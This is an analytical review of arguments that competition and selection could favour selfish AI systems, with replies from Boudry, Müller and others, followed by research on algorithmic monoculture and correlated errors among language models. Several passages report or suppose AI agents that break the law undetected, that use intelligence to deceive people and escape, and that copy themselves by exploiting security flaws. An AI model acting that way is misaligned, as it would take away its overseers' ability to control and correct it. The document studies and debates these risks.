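Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that market and military competition will have much worse results than misleading advertisements. The argument runs as follows:

1. Natural selection occurs wherever individuals vary, pass on their characteristics and differ in how much they reproduce. The evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin formulated these conditions, which do not require living things.
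2. AI systems meet the conditions. Many developers make different systems, reuse features of earlier ones, and copy some more than others.
3. Competition between companies and between countries will make this selection powerful enough to override safety measures, because those who hold back will lose to those who don't.
4. Natural selection tends to favour selfish behaviour. It can favour altruism under certain conditions, for instance between relatives, but these are unlikely to hold between AI systems and people.
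5. The most influential AI systems will therefore probably be selfish.

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates the argument, uses "selfish" for traits that expand AI systems' influence at the expense of humans, whether or not the systems have selfish motives. By this definition, an AI is selfish if it helps people build successors that are more intelligent but harder to understand.

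Hendrycks imagines one company telling its AI agent never to break the law, while a less responsible company tells its agent not to get caught. The agent that may break the law has more options, so it does better whenever breaking the law is profitable and safe, and other companies copy it. But if regulators caught most offences and imposed large fines, the law-abiding agent would have the advantage.

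El and Zou's experiment gives the argument limited support. Training on an audience's choices usually made the models less faithful to their sources, even though they were instructed to be faithful. But a misleading pitch benefits the seller, and nothing in the experiment made the models themselves more influential at people's expense.

### Breeders and ecosystems

Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions but deny that selfishness follows. Dog breeding also meets them, since dogs vary in temperament and inherit it, and breeders decide which dogs reproduce. Because breeders often killed aggressive dogs or kept them from reproducing, many breeds became docile. In their view, Hendrycks applies a fact about blind selection, in which nobody chooses what reproduces, to AI development, in which people do choose. GPT-4 did not produce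 GPT-5 by competing in the wild and making slightly different copies of itself.

Fierce competition between companies need not change this. Airlines compete for passengers, yet flying has become much safer, because passengers care about safety, regulators insist on it, and disasters are expensive. The security failures behind the 1988 Lockerbie bombing contributed to Pan Am's bankruptcy. Boudry and Friederich concede that AI is harder to regulate than aircraft, because it has far more uses and engineers understand it less well. They also warn that "domesticated" does not mean safe, since breeders have produced fighting dogs and an army might select AI systems for lethality.

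Their objection shows that selfishness doesn't follow from Lewontin's conditions alone. However, breeders also get unwanted traits that accompany the ones they select. El and Zou's models, for example, invented statistics without being asked to. Human selection protects against a harmful trait only if the people selecting can detect it and care enough to reject it.

*Evolvable AI* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, *PNAS*, April 2026) distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which humans set the criteria for success and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment and control erodes. Tierra, a simulation in which small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time, is an ecosystem, although its creators kept it inside a closed system. Parasites evolved there without anyone selecting for them.

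Müller and colleagues think domestication is a misleading comparison. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a summary from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, says that breeders have selected animals for traits that do not affect people's ability to control them. Developers, by contrast, select AI for intelligence, which may help it deceive people and escape. This understates what breeders did, because they also selected for docility, which makes animals easier to control. But the warning about intelligence does not depend on the comparison, and neither does the summary's other warning, that imperfect control favours whatever evades it, as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria.

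Open-weight models raise a further difficulty because no single breeder controls them. Boudry's *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* quotes Müller and colleagues as saying that this "looks less like husbandry and more like ecology". Such models are easy to copy and modify, and users, hobbyists and competitors all affect which versions spread. A company may select for docility, but a platform that later adopts the model may select for engagement, and a criminal may select for the ability to evade filters.

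Boudry replies that selection by many uncoordinated people still counts as breeding. Thousands of people with no common plan produced the crop varieties and dog breeds of the Middle Ages. The breeds diverged because the breeders had different aims. Boudry argues that similar variety among AI users should make it less likely that all systems become selfish. If someone selects an AI for addictiveness, he says, the harm comes from human aims such as profit, as it does with cigarettes. He later condensed these arguments into a letter to *PNAS*, which the journal published with a reply in July 2026.

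Boudry is right that having many human selectors does not make selection blind. But machine behaviours will diverge only if the selectors want different things. On Hugging Face, many developers working separately changed their models' licences in largely the same direction. A licence is a recorded trait rather than a behaviour, and shared tools may partly explain the pattern, but it shows that scattered control does not guarantee variety. Similarly, platforms all have a reason to select for engagement if they all earn money from it.

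*Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) argues that breeding itself can go wrong, because people can judge complex AI systems only by their outward behaviour, and tests of behaviour can miss rare catastrophic failures. It does not directly answer the point about many breeders. It also cites experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting, or did so by exploiting security flaws. It says that evolution did not produce these abilities, but that they could make an ecosystem scenario possible. It calls for regulation before the danger is certain, because the possible harm includes the collapse of society.

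In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry answers that breeders always judged animals by outward traits and knew nothing about their genes. The comparison is less reassuring than it sounds, because a fault in a popular model can appear wherever people use it, while one bad litter harms few people. If a model fails disastrously once in a million uses, a thousand tests have a 99.9 per cent chance of missing the failure. This is a strong reason for caution about testing, but it applies equally to a system that one company designed from scratch, without evolution.

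Both sides agree that blind evolution of AI would be dangerous, and Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. They disagree about how close current systems are to it. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose assessing five properties to find out:

- whether the system can create new copies or instances of itself without human help
- whether changes to its prompts, memory, tools or code persist in later versions
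- whether it has ways of producing variants, such as rewriting or fine-tuning itself
- whether rewards, market success or something else selects among the variants
- whether it has access to outside resources, such as cloud servers.

Most open-weight models vary, inherit traits and face some selection, but a person still has to download, modify and publish each new version, so they remain in a breeder scenario, however many breeders there are. An agent that could rent servers and install altered copies of itself would be much closer to an ecosystem scenario. To make a shift between the two visible, Rana and Singh want developers of high-impact agents to keep lineage records covering prompts, memory and tools as well as models.

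## When many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm

Copying and market selection can leave a whole industry relying on one algorithm. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) called this algorithmic monoculture in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, widened the term to cover systems that share parts, such as a dataset or a base model.

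Outcome homogenisation concerns results. It means that the same people get the same result from separate decision-makers more often than chance would give. Bommasani and colleagues measure it for bad results, by comparing how often all *k* systems fail the same person with how often they would do so if their failures were unrelated:

*H* = P(all *k* systems fail the person) / (*f*₁ × *f*₂ × … × *f*ₖ)

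Here *f*₁ is the failure rate of the first system, and so on. If two banks each wrongly reject 20 per cent of good borrowers and their mistakes are unrelated, both banks reject 4 per cent of good borrowers. If they wrongly reject the same 20 per cent, *H* is 5.

Monoculture and homogenisation can each occur without the other. Ten lenders with separately written software may all reject the same person because they check the same faulty credit record. Conversely, a job platform may use one algorithm to score how well each applicant suits each employer, and the same applicant may score low for a hospital and high for a school.

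### A better tool and worse hiring

The word "monoculture" comes from farming, where a single disease can destroy a crop if all the plants are of one variety. Kleinberg and Raghavan showed that algorithmic monoculture can do harm even without a shock of this kind. In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm chooses between its own judgement and a shared algorithm, which is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking. The firms then hire in random order, each taking the available candidate it ranks highest.

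The numbers in this example do not come from their paper. Three candidates are worth 1, 0 and 0 to either firm. The shared tool ranks them correctly with probability 0.7 and otherwise at random. Each firm's own judgement does so with probability 0.6, independently of the tool and of the other firm. The table gives the expected value of a firm's hire.

| | Rival uses the tool | Rival uses its own judgement |
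|---|---|---|
| Firm uses the tool | 0.450 | 0.513 |
| Firm uses its own judgement | 0.447 | 0.473 |

A firm does better with the tool whatever its rival does, so both firms adopt it. Each then expects 0.450, but would expect 0.473 if neither had adopted it.

The loss arises when a firm hires second. If the tool's first choice was wrong, its ranking must have been random, so the next name on the list is the best candidate only half the time. A firm using its own judgement would find the best candidate in 80 per cent of these cases, because its judgement adds new information. So when a rival using the tool hires first, the second firm gets the best candidate 10 per cent of the time if it also uses the tool and 16 per cent if it uses its own judgement.

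A firm that hires first gets the best candidate 80 per cent of the time with the tool and 73 per cent without it. This gain slightly outweighs the loss from hiring second, so a firm still does better by adopting the tool. But adopting it also leaves fewer good candidates for the rival, and the firm has no reason to consider that harm. Together, the firms would do best if only one adopted the tool. One or the other would then hire the best candidate 96 per cent of the time, compared with about 95 per cent if neither adopted it and 90 per cent if both did.

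Kleinberg and Raghavan proved a general version of this result under two conditions. The first is that when two equally accurate, independent rankings disagree about who is best, each ranking's first choice is better on average than its second. The second is that a firm hiring second does better when the firm before it is less accurate. Under these conditions, however good the firms' own judgement is, there is an algorithm more accurate than their own judgement that both will rationally adopt even though they would hire better people without it. They compare this to Braess's paradox, in which a new road makes everyone's journey slower.

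The harm is usually small and depends on the tool being only somewhat better. In the illustration, it occurs when the tool's probability of ranking correctly is between about 0.69 and 0.84. Above that range, both firms are better off with the tool than if neither had it. In one of Kleinberg and Raghavan's examples, the loss is about 4 per cent. In another, with three firms, the value per firm falls from 0.552 to 0.551. Under Plackett–Luce, one standard model of ranking errors, sharing an algorithm does no harm.

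Robert Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026), in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, proved a limit on how much value is lost when firms choose hiring tools in their own interest, for any number of firms and tools. If every tool is more likely to rank two candidates correctly than incorrectly, the total value of the people hired is at least half the best possible. This is because, if rivals have already hired many of the people who would be hired in the best arrangement, those people's value still counts towards the total. If many are still free, a firm could hire them by switching tools, so a firm with no reason to switch must already be doing about as well.

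According to *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), when firms share a ranking, total welfare can improve greatly if they use it strategically instead of following it blindly, because they can then avoid all pursuing the same candidates.

### Shared data and shared models

Bommasani and colleagues proposed the component-sharing hypothesis, that systems built from the same parts will more often fail the same people. They tested it in 2022, mostly on models much simpler than today's. In one experiment, they trained sets of models on credit or US census records. Each model in a set predicted something different about the same people, such as whether they had a job or health insurance. In some sets, all the models learned from the same records, and in others each model learned from separate records from the same source.

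The two kinds of set had almost identical error rates, but models that shared records generally had more failures in common. There were exceptions, including cases where separate records led to more shared failures. Homogenisation was also stronger for individuals than for racial groups, so an audit that compares only groups could miss it.

Sharing a base model had mixed effects. The researchers trained models to detect earrings and necklaces in photographs of celebrities. Contrary to the hypothesis, models trained from scratch on these photographs had more failures in common than models built on CLIP, a base model trained on a much larger collection of images. The researchers suggest that the models trained from scratch had all learned the quirks of the smaller dataset.

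Models built on CLIP had more failures in common when the researchers kept its weights unchanged than when they fine-tuned them. This fits the hypothesis, as well as the evidence that further training can change much of what a model inherits. But the number of shared weights is a poor predictor of shared failures. With the language model RoBERTa, a method that left 99.92 per cent of the weights unchanged produced about as much homogenisation as full fine-tuning.

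Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, distinguish two reasons why models trained on the same dataset may all fail the same person. One is chance in the training process. Retraining with different random numbers can then produce a model that gets the person right. Firms lose this source of variety if they copy each other's code along with the seed that generates those numbers (42 is a popular choice).

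The other reason is a gap in the data. If a qualified group makes up a share *p* of the population, the probability that *n* random records include none of its members is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a group of one in a thousand and a dataset of 1,000 records, this is 37 per cent. If the group is missing, every model trained on that dataset may reject all of its members. Tripling the number of records would reduce the probability to 5 per cent, but retraining on the same records would not help.

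### Correlated errors in language models

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined whether language models from different companies make the same mistakes. It compared how 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked wrong answers at random. For 349 models on a harder test, they matched 42 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent at random.

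Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often. More accurate models also agreed more often, even when they came from different companies. A Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two.

Some of this agreement may arise only because certain questions have a wrong answer that many models choose. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, allowed for this in a study of 38 models and ten benchmarks. For each pair of models, they used the other 36 to estimate how often wrong answers to each question coincide. The remaining agreement, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum, averaged 0.17 for the pairs whose writing had the most similar patterns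 and 0.09 for those with the least similar. But the estimate does not account for hard questions, which both models tend to get wrong and which may explain part of the remaining agreement.

Forecasting raises the same problem. According to *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77. Sensible forecasters will all be wrong when something unlikely happens, so part of this correlation would arise even if the models had nothing in common. Human forecasters face surprises too, and their errors typically correlate at only 0.1 to 0.3, but those figures come from other research.

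Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, argue that every such measure depends on two choices by the analyst. One is the null model, which defines how much agreement to expect from independent systems. They reanalysed the data of Kim and colleagues with a null model from educational testing, in which the probability that model *j* answers question *i* correctly is

Φ(*a*ᵢ*θ*ⱼ + *d*ᵢ).

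Here *θ* is the model's ability, *d* is how easy the question is, *a* is how strongly the question separates able models from weak ones, and Φ turns the result into a probability. Including *d* sharply reduced most of the excess agreement and made some of it slightly negative.

The other choice is which systems to include. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, they found almost no excess agreement, because questions that all these models got wrong looked hard. When they added other companies' models, some of which got those questions right, the OpenAI models looked correlated again. Monoculture is therefore hardest to detect when all the systems studied fail on the same questions. Jo and colleagues also proved that a sufficiently detailed null model can explain away any pattern of agreement, for instance by assigning each model a separate probability of success on each question.

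A partial solution is to judge difficulty using a separate group of models. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, did this in a study of AI judges, models that choose the better of two answers. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each chose correctly 91 to 93 per cent of the time. Their errors had an average correlation *ρ* of 0.56, and they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The researchers estimate how many independent judges would provide as much information as *n* correlated ones:

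*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

For these three judges, the answer is about 1.4.

In a wider comparison that included three Gemini models, errors were about as correlated between judges from different companies as between judges from the same company. Adjusting for how hard each choice was for smaller open-weight models barely changed the average correlation on one dataset (from 0.465 to 0.467) and lowered it from 0.42 to 0.38 on another. This is good evidence that ordinary difficulty doesn't explain the shared errors. They could still come from problems that are hard only for strong models, or from mistakes in the answer key, which would make all accurate judges appear wrong together.

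### Who is left out

Hedden and Raghavan (2026) argue in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* that a person rejected by one firm can still be hired by another that uses the same algorithm. They are replying to the many critics who fear that under monoculture, anyone rejected by one firm will be rejected by all. If firms hire one after another from the same ranking, the runner-up at the first firm gets the job at the second. As long as the number of jobs is fixed and nobody can hold two, the same number of people will be without work whether or not firms share an algorithm.

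In their example, three candidates compete for one job at each of two firms. A shared algorithm can rank the candidates in six ways, and a given candidate is left jobless in the two rankings that place them last. If each firm has its own algorithm, there are 36 combinations of rankings. The candidate is jobless if the first firm prefers someone else (four of its six rankings) and the second firm prefers the other remaining candidate (three of its six). That happens in 12 of the 36 combinations, or one third, the same share as with a shared algorithm.

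This calculation treats all rankings as equally likely, but real algorithms may be biased. Sharing an algorithm can then affect who is left out, though not how many. Hedden and Raghavan argue that sharing could make the exclusion of a whole group more or less likely. If every available algorithm puts some group at the very bottom, a shared one will shut out the group it puts there, while a mixture might not. If no algorithm is that biased, a shared one cannot shut out a whole group, but an unlucky combination of different ones still could.

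Their argument holds only if the number of places is fixed and each person can take only one. Interviews don't meet the second condition, because one applicant can have many. In a simulation by Kim and colleagues, each firm used a language model to choose a quarter of the applicants for interview. When 20 firms used randomly chosen models, about 20 per cent of applicants got no interview, compared with 0.3 per cent if each firm had picked applicants independently at random. Some of the applicants who got no interview may have been unsuitable. Hedden and Raghavan also doubt that an interview is worth much to someone who does not get the job.

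Kim and colleagues then simulated a market with 60 applicants and 30 jobs. When all firms used the same model, applicants who found work were more likely to get a job they wanted, because the same people received most of the offers and could choose among them. But the applicants whom human raters considered best were less likely to be hired than when firms used different models. Firms did best when they all chose among the latest models of five companies. These models' errors were more correlated than those of randomly chosen models, but their accuracy apparently mattered more.

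Lending may not meet the first condition. Hedden and Raghavan treat lending as roughly similar to hiring, because lenders have limited money and borrowers can take on only so much debt. But a bank that lends to everyone above a fixed credit score, and can raise more money when more people qualify, has no fixed number of loans. Suppose five such banks each wrongly reject 20 per cent of good borrowers. If they share an algorithm, 20 per cent of good borrowers can't get a loan from any of them. If their errors are independent, the figure is 0.2⁵, or about 3 in 10,000.

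### Lost information

Hedden and Raghavan take more seriously the objection that monoculture wastes information. Independent judgements can correct each other, as in the hiring illustration. Separate decision-makers may also try options that a single algorithm would ignore, and Hedden and Raghavan consider this perhaps the strongest objection.

One mathematical model treats decision-making as a repeated choice between two options with unknown success rates, in which everyone picks the option with the better record so far. If the better option has an unlucky start, people may stop trying it and never discover their mistake. When everyone shares one record, the search ends there, but if several groups keep separate records, another group may still find the better option. A proof shows that, over a long enough period, separate groups are more likely than a single group to produce enough information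 to identify it.

Hiring forces some experimentation, because firms cannot all employ the same person. Even so, separate algorithms outperformed a single shared one in a simulation with 100 candidates and 200 rounds of hiring. The objection to sharing an algorithm is weaker in practice, because search engines and job platforms deliberately show some less proven options to learn more about them.

Combining several algorithms into one might preserve the information. In another simulation, with 1,000 candidates, firms hired the best people when they all used the average of their separate estimates. They did slightly worse when each relied on its own estimate, and worse still when they shared a single one. Averaging helps because every decision uses all the available information. But somebody still has to produce the separate estimates, which may be expensive. Hedden and Raghavan note that if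 the estimates come from hiring managers, asking every manager might defeat the purpose of having an algorithm.

The simulated estimates also had independent errors, which language models do not. According to *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3 per cent of legal questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5 per cent. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions, but when models were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time on average. Voting helped the three leading judges tested by Hossain and colleagues slightly, raising accuracy from an individual average of 92 per cent to 93.3 per cent. Weaker models with different errors added more independent information, but including them can lower accuracy. On the same choices, a vote of six leading models and five weaker ones was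 right 91.5 per cent of the time.

### A market that responds

These models of hiring leave out prices, and prices might lead decision-makers to choose differently from one another. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) simulated a freight market with 50 shippers and 20 carriers over 30 days. Language models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google acted for the shippers and chose carriers each day by price and reliability. On the first day, GPT models sent up to 38 of the 50 requests to the same carrier. Claude and Gemini models also chose that carrier most often. It combined a low price with high reliability, so choosing it was not obviously a mistake.

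The shippers' shared first choice could not carry everyone's freight, so the market passed many requests on to their second or third choices. Carriers with too much demand also raised their prices. If demand was twice a carrier's capacity, for example, its price rose by 10 per cent a day, up to a cap. Shippers responded by trying cheap newcomers that had no customer ratings, and these newcomers then earned ratings close to their true reliability. The shippers' initial agreement therefore faded, but how far it faded and which carriers became dominant varied widely between simulated markets.

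The platform's rules made a large difference. Demand was much more concentrated when shippers saw more than about ten carriers at once, except when Claude made the choices. Showing each carrier's remaining capacity reduced concentration by a third and doubled shippers' net benefit. Splitting the shippers among the three companies' models had no clear effect. With only five to ten runs per condition, the researchers could have missed a small effect, but a large one was unlikely because all three companies' models favoured the same carrier from the start.
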